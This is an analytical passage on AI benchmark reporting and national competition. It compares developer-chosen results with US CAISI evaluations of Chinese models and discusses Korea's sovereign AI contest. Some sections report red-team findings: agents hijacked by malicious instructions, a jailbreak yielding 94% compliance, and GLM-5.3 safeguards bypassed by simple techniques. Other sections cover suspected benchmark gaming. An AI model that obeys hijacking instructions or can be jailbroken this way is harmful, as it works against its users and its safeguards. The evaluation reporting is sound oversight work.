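Developers have been much more willing to discuss national standing when addressing governments. In a March 2025 letter to the White House about the coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. In an essay that January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and argued for stricter export controls on chips. Both used the American lead to support policies that would help American developers,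 though OpenAI stressed that it was small and Amodei that it still existed.

This is direct evidence that companies use national rank in lobbying. Lobbying gives them a reason to care how the gap looks, and a company asking for help may prefer its country's lead to look fragile, even if national pride would favour a secure one. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reasoned that American AI companies wouldn't lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat, meaning a threat to their business rather than their prestige. Krikorian was inferring their motives from outside, and Mozilla has long favoured open software.

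The best-known Chinese testimony on national competition is about originality rather than leaderboards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years between Chinese and American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He worried that China would always be a follower unless that changed. Liang has the power to decide what DeepSeek tests and publishes, and he was expressing a concern about national standing. But he didn't connect that concern to the choice of tests, and a high score on an American benchmark wouldn't resolve it, since an imitator can get one too.

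## Government tests compared with developers' own results

Developers choose the tests, the harness and the rivals in their release documents, but a government testing the same model makes those choices itself. CAISI published six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with Britain's AISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the US government has since renamed the body, but all six evaluations came out under the old name.

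| Published | Model | Subjects | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind American models on almost every test |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model so far, below the leading American ones |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind, but often cheaper |
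| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, agent security, safeguards | Level with an American model from December 2025 |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Hacking | Best open model, far below the leading American ones |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | The new best open model |

### The first two reports

Some of the widest gaps in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation were in security, which capability leaderboards don't measure. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

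CAISI's December report on Kimi K2 Thinking listed scores on eight capability tests for Chinese and American models, and which country came out ahead depended on which American model was used for comparison. DeepSeek V3.1 lost to GPT-5, a closed model, on all eight tests, but it beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on all except the two hacking tests. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven tests and GPT-5 on one, a maths test. Someone choosing an open model could have concluded from these scores that the Chinese models were ahead.

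CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits most of the table, but the score on one hacking test rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, and both maths scores rose by about seven points. CAISI also said that the model had advanced the open-weight frontier.

### DeepSeek V4: two months or eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind the leading models on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI inferred the two-month gap from DeepSeek's reported scores, which put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's own written estimate was three to six months, which is closer to CAISI's result than the gap its benchmark scores implied.

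False scores, favourable settings or a favourable choice of tests could each make an eight-month lag look like two months. False scores seem unlikely, because inventing them would be risky when anyone can download the model and test it. CAISI also got 90% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, close to DeepSeek's 90.1%. However, CAISI ran the test to check that it had set the model up correctly, not to audit DeepSeek, and the match covers only one of 22 scores. The match also doesn't rule out leaked test questions.

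Settings mattered on at least one test. DeepSeek reported that V4 scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions to the model, its agent software and its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. However, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only about two points, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's test. The two models were nearly tied in DeepSeek's table, but the American model led by five points under CAISI's settings. Either DeepSeek had found settings that suited V4 unusually well, or CAISI's settings suited it badly.

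The token limit could have had that effect. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for each task in SWE-bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, distinct input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, count at a further 2%. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and takes in 5 million, of which 500,000 are distinct, uses 300,000 + 115,000 + 100,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, which is over the limit. A model that reasons at great length will run out sooner than a terse one, so although using the same limit for every model is fair in one sense, scores depend on economy as well as skill.

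The choice of tests explains much more of the difference, as CAISI's results show.

| Test | Access to tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
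| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 is at most 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the first six tests and at least 33 points behind on the last three. It scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the first five. DeepSeek's report included none of the last three tests. Even if every score were correct, a reader who saw only tests like the first six would conclude that V4 was close to the frontier.

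CAISI could likewise have made V4 look weaker by running 30 tests and publishing only the nine on which it did worst. CAISI says it didn't do this, and that it committed to its full set of benchmarks before seeing results. That makes its eight-month estimate more credible than one based on tests that either side chose after seeing the results. But a tester that commits in advance can still choose the kinds of test on which it expects foreign models to do badly.

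DeepSeek can't have hidden results on all three tests, because PortBench is CAISI's private test and DeepSeek couldn't have run it. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks from the public. DeepSeek chose which tests to include in its table, but CAISI's evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek knew how badly V4 would do on the others, let alone that it was defending China's standing.

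The contrast between near-ties and wide gaps is partly arithmetic. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 scored 90%, or nine right answers for each wrong one, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, or 24 for each wrong one. GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer were therefore about 2.7 times V4's. On PortBench, where V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, the ratio was about 4.5, though this comparison is loose because PortBench gives partial credit. V4 is further behind on PortBench by either measure, but comparing a 34-point gap with a 6-point gap exaggerates the contrast because GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on the science test.

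### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI avoids this ceiling problem by using item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Arena uses the same curve for votes, with a second model in place of the task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. For the V4 report, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

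CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, which means it solves the task 14/15 of the time, or about 93%.

A 14-fold difference in odds can produce scores as close as 44% and 78% because the formula applies to each task separately, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 solved half the tasks in a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would average 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve the easy tasks 99% of the time and the hard ones 61% of the time, for an average of 80%.

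Each of the two ability estimates has a 95% margin of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between the estimates is 460 ± 40 points, and the odds ratio is between about 11 and 18. GPT-5.5 came out about eight months after GPT-5, and V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, so the American frontier gained roughly 57 points a month over that period. At that pace, 40 points is less than a month of progress, so random error can't explain the difference between two months and eight.

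Those margins don't account for the choice of tests or their weights. CAISI gives equal weight to its five fields and to each benchmark within a field. Three maths tests share one fifth of the total, so adding more maths competitions wouldn't help V4. But ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in the results table, appears to carry a fifth of the weight alone. Weighting mainly science and maths would be just as reasonable and would give V4 a much shorter lag.

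CAISI's formula also gives each model a single ability score. Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points, which should give it about three times V4's odds of solving any given task. Yet V4 scored higher on four of the nine tests. Those leads are small, and some may be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that V4's ability varies across types of task in a way that a single score can't show. CAISI says it chose this simple version of the method partly because it predicts results well.

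V4's hacking score of 32% is partly an estimate. CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used item response theory to predict its results on the rest. The gap to GPT-5.5 is so large that a modest error wouldn't change which model ranks higher.

### GLM-5.2 and the results Z.ai didn't publish

CAISI finished its next report on July 8, 2026, and NIST (2026) published it on July 17. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also found those two models level, using its own set of short hacking tasks.

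CAISI compared its findings on each subject with what Z.ai had published. Z.ai had published no benchmark results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. In CAISI's tests, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked Z.ai's model, and the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

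Z.ai published no results from tests like these, even on resistance to hijacking, where GLM-5.2 beat the other open models. This suggests that the company hadn't run the tests or didn't think its customers wanted them, rather than that it hid only the embarrassing results. Outsiders can't tell which of the two explanations is right, and without CAISI's tests they wouldn't have known any of these results.

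Z.ai did publish results on coding, but CAISI disagreed with Z.ai's interpretation of them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
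| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by nearly 12 points on the public SWE-bench Verified, so the disagreement doesn't rest only on a private test. It doesn't make Z.ai's claim false, however, because CAISI used its own agent software and token limits and didn't repeat the equal-token comparison on which Z.ai based its claim.

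The maths results depended on the prompt. CAISI used one that Z.ai recommends, which calls for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores on the maths tests were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2's 98.6% on OTIS-AIME would then have been between about 89% and 94%, clearly below the best American models instead of tied with them. The prompt contains no mathematics, so it presumably helped by getting the model to answer in a form that it handled well or the grader could read.

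CAISI used Z.ai's prompt to test GLM-5.2, so the Chinese model benefited from its developer's knowledge. That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do. But a tester that wanted an unflattering result could have used a plain prompt for every model, called this equal treatment, and lowered GLM-5.2's score by several points without falsifying any results.

### Kimi K3's hacking scores

Kimi K3 ranked close to the best American models on general leaderboards in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind them at hacking. The two government bodies tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder.

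| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The count of serious outcomes is stronger evidence. Kimi K3 had none in 41 tasks, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 9%, far below the American models' 49%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder for all the models.

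The institutes' chart of hacking ability over time is weaker evidence, because Kimi K3's position on it rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider error bar for this reason, but the error bar accounts for the small number of tasks, not for all 41 of them concerning one component of the Chrome browser. A model could be unusually bad at that component and better elsewhere. The models ranked in the same order on the network attack, which gives some reassurance.

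Small differences between such scores deserve little attention. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in the report CAISI finished two weeks earlier. That three-point difference is small compared with the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, but it would matter if two models' scores were close.

Kimi K3's uneven results could have causes other than selective reporting. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model on answers from Claude, as Kratsios alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training material would have lacked such answers, which would explain why the model scored well on coding but poorly on hacking. A simpler possible explanation is that Moonshot focused on the coding skills its customers pay for and didn't train the model much in hacking.

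### What Z.ai published next

In the first of its two July reports, CAISI noted that Z.ai had published nothing on hacking. Z.ai did publish hacking scores when it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai reported that the model beat American competition on the security benchmark CyberGym, 84.5% to 83.8%, but lost on ExploitBench, 54.4% to 78.0%. CAISI had used ExploitBench in both July reports.

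This is the closest that these evaluations come to showing that a government test changed what a developer reports. Z.ai filled one of the gaps within a month, publishing a score that trailed by more than 23 points. But it might have published the same scores if CAISI had never tested GLM-5.2, because hacking ability had become a selling point since Anthropic's Mythos models and Z.ai was marketing GLM-5.3 for cyber defence. As disclosure theory predicts, Z.ai also had less to gain from withholding results because it knew that CAISI would probably run ExploitBench anyway.

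Two governments then tested the new model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that CAISI's September 17 assessment rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on October 30 and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Z.ai's own score of 54.4% is also a little more than double the 24.4% that GLM-5.2 scored in the joint assessment. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI used different agent software, but nothing here suggests that Z.ai inflated its score.

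The safeguards are more contentious. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights and said it had added protections. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past those protections between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose both the tests and the comparison, so these figures are self-reported results about a rival. They do agree with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks, and with the two institutes' similar finding for Kimi K3.

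### How far to trust the tester

In 2025 NIST described CAISI as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI's current remit at NIST includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. That remit gives CAISI a reason to prefer a comfortable American lead, much as the World Bank had a reason to please China when it needed China's support. Nobody has shown that CAISI changed a score for this reason, and most of its choices are open to inspection.

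CAISI's private tests are the main exception. Outsiders can't check PortBench for faulty tasks, or for tasks that happen to favor the American models CAISI's staff may have used to build it. In May 2026 CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a longer account of its method. Its July report explains how it draws its trend lines, but PortBench's tasks remain private, as they must to stay out of models' training data. The best answer to these doubts is that V4 was also far behind on ARC-AGI-2, and GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and CAISI created neither test.

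Readers also have to take the pre-commitment on trust, because CAISI's report on V4 gives no date for it and links to no public copy of the list. The July report offers some indirect support, since eight of the nine capability tests in its table are the same as in May. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, added ExploitBench, and did not repeat the statement about pre-commitment. The apparent narrowing of the national gap from eight months to six is therefore based on two slightly different sets of tests.

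CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards on closed American models for capability tests but left them on for safety tests. Each setting suits its purpose, and CAISI discloses both. But an American model can then score high both for hacking and for refusing to help with it, even though the public cannot buy a version that does both. Moonshot did the opposite in its own table, where Claude Fable 5's safeguards counted against it. CAISI's approach is better for comparing which country can build the stronger model, while Moonshot's more accurately reflects how much help an ordinary user can get.

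CAISI tested the Chinese models differently, by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek add to their online services. CAISI warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security. Since anyone can run the weights in the same way, this is a fair test of an open model, but not of the product that most of Z.ai's paying customers use.

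The cost comparisons can depend heavily on which American model is chosen. In 2025 NIST said that one American reference model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. For V4, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

This filter leaves out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the models that V4 matched on DeepSeek's own tests. Both must have failed on price, and V4 would have looked cheap next to either. If V4 is eight months behind, as CAISI believes, GPT-5.4 mini is a sensible match, with 749 points to V4's 800. CAISI's conclusion about cost therefore depends on its conclusion about capability.

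V4 cost less than even this low-priced OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50), so which model was cheaper depended on the task. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its comparison leaves out the cost of each model's failures.

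CAISI published that result although it favoured DeepSeek. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models, and its estimate of the national gap shrank between May and July. An institute producing only propaganda could easily have avoided all three. The comparisons with UK AISI are stronger evidence, since a second institute would have had to make the same mistakes. But Britain and Japan are both American allies, and CAICT withholds most developers' names, so there is no equivalent Chinese check.

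The biggest gap in CAISI's record is the lack of reports on American models. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications included assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but no comparable report devoted to an American model since CAISI took over from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The older institute had tested a model jointly with its British counterpart before release. Since then, the published reports have included American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report shows that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 70.5% to 48.4% on a hacking test, but not whether either company's own choice of tests makes its model look months more advanced than it is.

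This is partly because CAISI can download open-weight Chinese models without permission, whereas it tests closed American models under voluntary agreements. A company that expected a harsh public report might not sign another agreement. The Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish its research on Chinese models, with no matching instruction for American ones. However, CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that it needed no agreement to test, and used the results only as a comparison for DeepSeek and Kimi.

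## South Korea's contest to choose national AI models

In South Korea, test scores help decide which companies receive money and computing power, whereas a good score from CAISI brings a developer neither. The Independent AI Foundation Model project, which the government announced in June 2025, is a contest that eliminates Korean developers in successive rounds. It is the clearest case of a state tying support to benchmark results, although benchmarks account for only 40 of the 100 points and the team that did best on them in the second round was eliminated.

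### What the teams were competing for

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen consortia entered the contest. In August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to score them about every six months and drop the weakest each time until two were left.

For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and gave them to the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on training data, most of it shared, and offered each team about $2 million to buy its own data. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million, which is very small by the standards of American AI companies.

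The prize matters much more to some teams than to others. Each team in the third round gets 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which cost the government about 40 billion won per team to rent, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*. Upstage had recently won approval for an investment 14 times that size, 560 billion won, from the National Growth Fund. Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined later, had just raised 24 billion won, less than the cost of one team's chips for a single round.

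The government wants a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the latest leading models, and for the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Companies have adopted this language. SK Telecom (2025) announced its first contest model, A.X K1, as "positioning Korea for Global Top 3 AI Powers". The press release repeatedly mentions the model's 519 billion parameters but gives no benchmark scores. Evidently, companies can use a large parameter count instead of a leaderboard result to present a model as a national achievement.

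### How the government scored the teams

| Part | First round, January 2026 | Second round, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40 points) | 13 common tests (20), a government agency's tests (10), five tests against a target model (10) | Artificial Analysis's index (25), the agency's tests (15) |
| Experts (35 points) | 10 outside experts | 10 outside experts |
| Users (25 points) | 49 expert users | 49 expert users (15), 185 members of the public (10) |

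The agency is the National Information Society Agency (NIA). The experts read each team's technical report and plans, and in the first round they also examined the models' training logs.

The first round measured teams partly against models they had chosen. At the results briefing, vice science minister Ryu Je-myung referred to "the target models each company set", according to a transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Ryu said the ministry and the teams had agreed to add individual tests because common tests couldn't reflect the differences between the consortia. Digital Today reports that each team took five tests suited to comparison with its target, but it doesn't identify who picked the tests.

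Choosing the target could be worth several points. Suppose a team gets full marks for matching its target and proportionally fewer for falling short. A model that scores 72% on a test would get all the points against a target that also scores 72%, but 80% of them against one that scores 90%. The ministry's formula may differ, but LG and Upstage both got 10 out of 10 on this part, while the best result on the common tests was 14.4 out of 20. Ryu acknowledged concerns that individual tests might favour certain companies but said the ministry had confirmed that they didn't, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The second round had no individual tests.

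### Why Naver went out

LG AI Research won the first round with 90.2 points. The five teams averaged 79.7, so the other four averaged about 77. The government eliminated NC AI, which came last, and Naver Cloud, even though it finished in the top four.

Naver had taken its video and audio encoders from an existing open model, which Kan and colleagues identify as part of Alibaba's Qwen family, and used their weights unchanged. Encoders turn images or sound into a form that a language model can use. The project's rules excluded models made by fine-tuning foreign ones, and the ministry interpreted this to mean that a team could borrow a design but had to train the weights from scratch. Naver replied that the encoders were a small part of its system and that it had its own encoders. Kan and colleagues say the rules on borrowing were unclear until after the teams had submitted their models. Naver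 accepted the decision and declined to reapply, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

Unlike a ranking by country, the contest considered where a model's parts came from, which gives other teams a reason to train more of their models themselves. But the evidence against Naver came from its own technical report, so teams also have a reason to write less candid reports. Checking the training logs should weaken that incentive.

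The ministry announced LG's total, the averages and the best score in each part. It withheld the other teams' scores and ranks to avoid harming the companies. The public could see how well the best team had done but not how badly the weakest had, as when a developer publishes only its best results.

### The benchmark leader loses

Two teams were out of the contest instead of one, so the government held an extra competition and chose Motif, a company with fewer than 30 staff. Five of the eight judges who chose Motif had served on earlier panels for the project, according to material submitted to parliament and reported by 최 (2026) in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*.

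For the second round, the government commissioned Artificial Analysis, a private American firm, to test all four models. The firm's composite index, which companies already used in their marketing, supplied a quarter of the points in this contest for Korean public money. Motif's model scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. The ministry eliminated Motif five days after those scores came out. The full results appear in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

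| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Before these figures were public, Park (2026) asked in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot* how Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index could shrink to a 4-point gap in the benchmark part. Park suspected that Motif had lost some of its lead on the NIA's tests of Korean and safety, and complained that the ministry hadn't published its conversion formula.

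The full scores suggest a simpler answer, which is that the ministry treated the index as a percentage of the 25 points available, even though the best model in the world scored only 63. Motif scored 47.4 on the index and received 11.9 points, while SK Telecom scored 35 and received 8.8. Each point on the index was therefore worth only a quarter of a point in the contest.

Other conversions would have been just as easy to defend. These totals are approximate because most of the published index scores are rounded.

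| How the index converts to 25 points | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a percentage, as the ministry apparently did | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Full marks for equalling the world's best model | 75.7 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 72.7 |
| Full marks for the best of the four teams | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 |

Under the last rule, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. Even when a government fixes a contest's weights in advance, as this one did, the outcome can depend on a conversion that few people notice.

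The users' scores also decided the result. On benchmark and expert scores alone, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1. *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026) reports that the users knew which company had made each model. LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, unlike Motif. If being less well known lowered Motif's user score by more than 3.2 points out of 25, Motif lost its place because of it. Nobody has measured that effect, and Motif would also have got these scores if its model did well on benchmarks but was awkward to use.

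Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling" because they consider its model the best open one from outside China. They also argue that some of the experts' criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", favour large companies. That is probably true, but a government that wants people to use a Korean model has good reason to ask who will distribute it.

### Suspicions of training for the test

Before the second round, the American data company AfterQuery contacted teams and suggested that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to industry sources cited by 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Koreans in the industry call tuning a model for particular benchmarks "benchmaxing". If true, the company's approach to the teams shows how quickly a market can form around a score that a government rewards, though AfterQuery could make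 the same offer to any developer that wants to impress customers.

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate suspicions of benchmaxing. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Critics replied that the firm can see only a model's answers, not its training data. Its check is therefore weaker than the Zurich researchers' check of K2 Think, whose training data was public.

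Some of the surviving teams now want benchmarks to count for less. One team's representative said that even a fairly small model could raise its score by concentrating on a particular benchmark. This may be right, but every surviving team had scored below Motif on the index and stood to gain if benchmarks counted for less.

### How the scores became public

On August 18 the ministry named the three remaining teams but gave only average scores and the gaps between first and last place. Two days later it named the winner of each part, as it had in January. On August 27 it published every team's scores, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

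Motif, which lost, therefore learned more from the ministry than the public had in the first round. It had a commercial reason to want its benchmark win on the record. It first accepted the result, then objected nine days later (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). Other teams complained that Motif was attacking the evaluation without answering doubts about its own model. The ministry pointed out that no team had objected to the final rules when it circulated them before the evaluation. On September 10 the agency running the contest dismissed the objection (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*), and the ministry said it would explain the reasons to Motif separately.

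### A new project and an unsettled final round

Even Motif was far from the national target of 95% of frontier performance, which the ministry said would have taken more than 57 points on the index. Fifty-seven is 95% of 60, but the leading models scored between 61 and 63. At the August briefing, officials discussed restructuring the project and concentrating chips and money on one developer instead of several.

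By October officials had decided to keep the contest and start a separate "Frontier AI" project, with about 4.7 trillion won from the government and matching private investment. Vice Minister Ryu said the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April had prompted the rethink by convincing companies and experts that the existing budget was too small. Ryu said in an interview that Korea could not realistically compete on equal terms with the richest American companies but could aim to come close to China's best models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). Korea's standing against foreign models thus affected the government's planned spending more than it affected the contest's tests.

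Sources give different end dates for the contest because the timetable slipped. In January, officials expected to choose the final two teams by the end of 2026, and *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026) still gave that date in August. Under the ministry's later timetable, the teams will work until the end of January 2027 and the evaluation will finish in mid-February (이, 2026, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*). Once the rules are final, the ministry plans to have each company confirm in writing that it understands them.

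On November 3 the ministry and the teams were still discussing the rules and were considering hiding the names of companies and models from users, as Arena does. Officials had earlier objected that a user could find out a model's identity by asking it questions. That would weaken a blind test, but company names would still influence users less than if they were visible from the start.

How much weight the index should have is also undecided. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, who would use foreign indexes only as a pass mark or for 20% to 30% of the score. Lee warns that if they count for more, the national budget will be optimised for a foreign leaderboard. The 25% weight in the second round was already within that limit.

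### What the teams changed

The large companies built bigger models. SK Telecom went from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion in its second contest model, A.X K2, and hopes to reach a trillion. LG said a much larger model was strategically necessary to compete with the world's best, and admitted that its progress since the first round might look modest. Both companies scored lower on the index than start-ups with models less than half as big. Developers elsewhere were also building larger models, so the contest may have affected only when the companies built theirs.

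In June Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, announced that an interim model had passed 40 points on the index and set public targets of 50 for the summer and 60 for the end of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*. Kim compared the model with those of Mistral, "Europe's leading AI company", which had 39 points, and Canada's Cohere, which had 37. He thus presented the score as a national comparison, against rivals that Upstage could beat. In August Upstage's contest model scored 37. A change in the index or in the model could explain the drop, but anyone who remembered only the June announcement would have overestimated Upstage's position.

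SK Telecom preferred an average of 14 Korean and foreign benchmarks, on which it reported a gain of 32.2 percentage points over its previous model. It also claimed a gain of about 83.9 points on tests of long texts and agents, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. If that figure is right, the old model scored at most about 16% on those tests, so the company or the reporters may have confused percentage points with per cent. SK Telecom came third of four on Artificial Analysis's index, for which it didn't choose the tests.

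Teams also adapted to the parts of the contest that weren't benchmarks, as the research on law schools would predict. *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'* (유, 2026) reports that before the second round, teams shifted their attention from scores alone to examples of real use. Upstage connected its model to the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom supplied one for defence. The judges praised both. Companies will apparently put effort into practical use if a government rewards it, although customers also want practical use.

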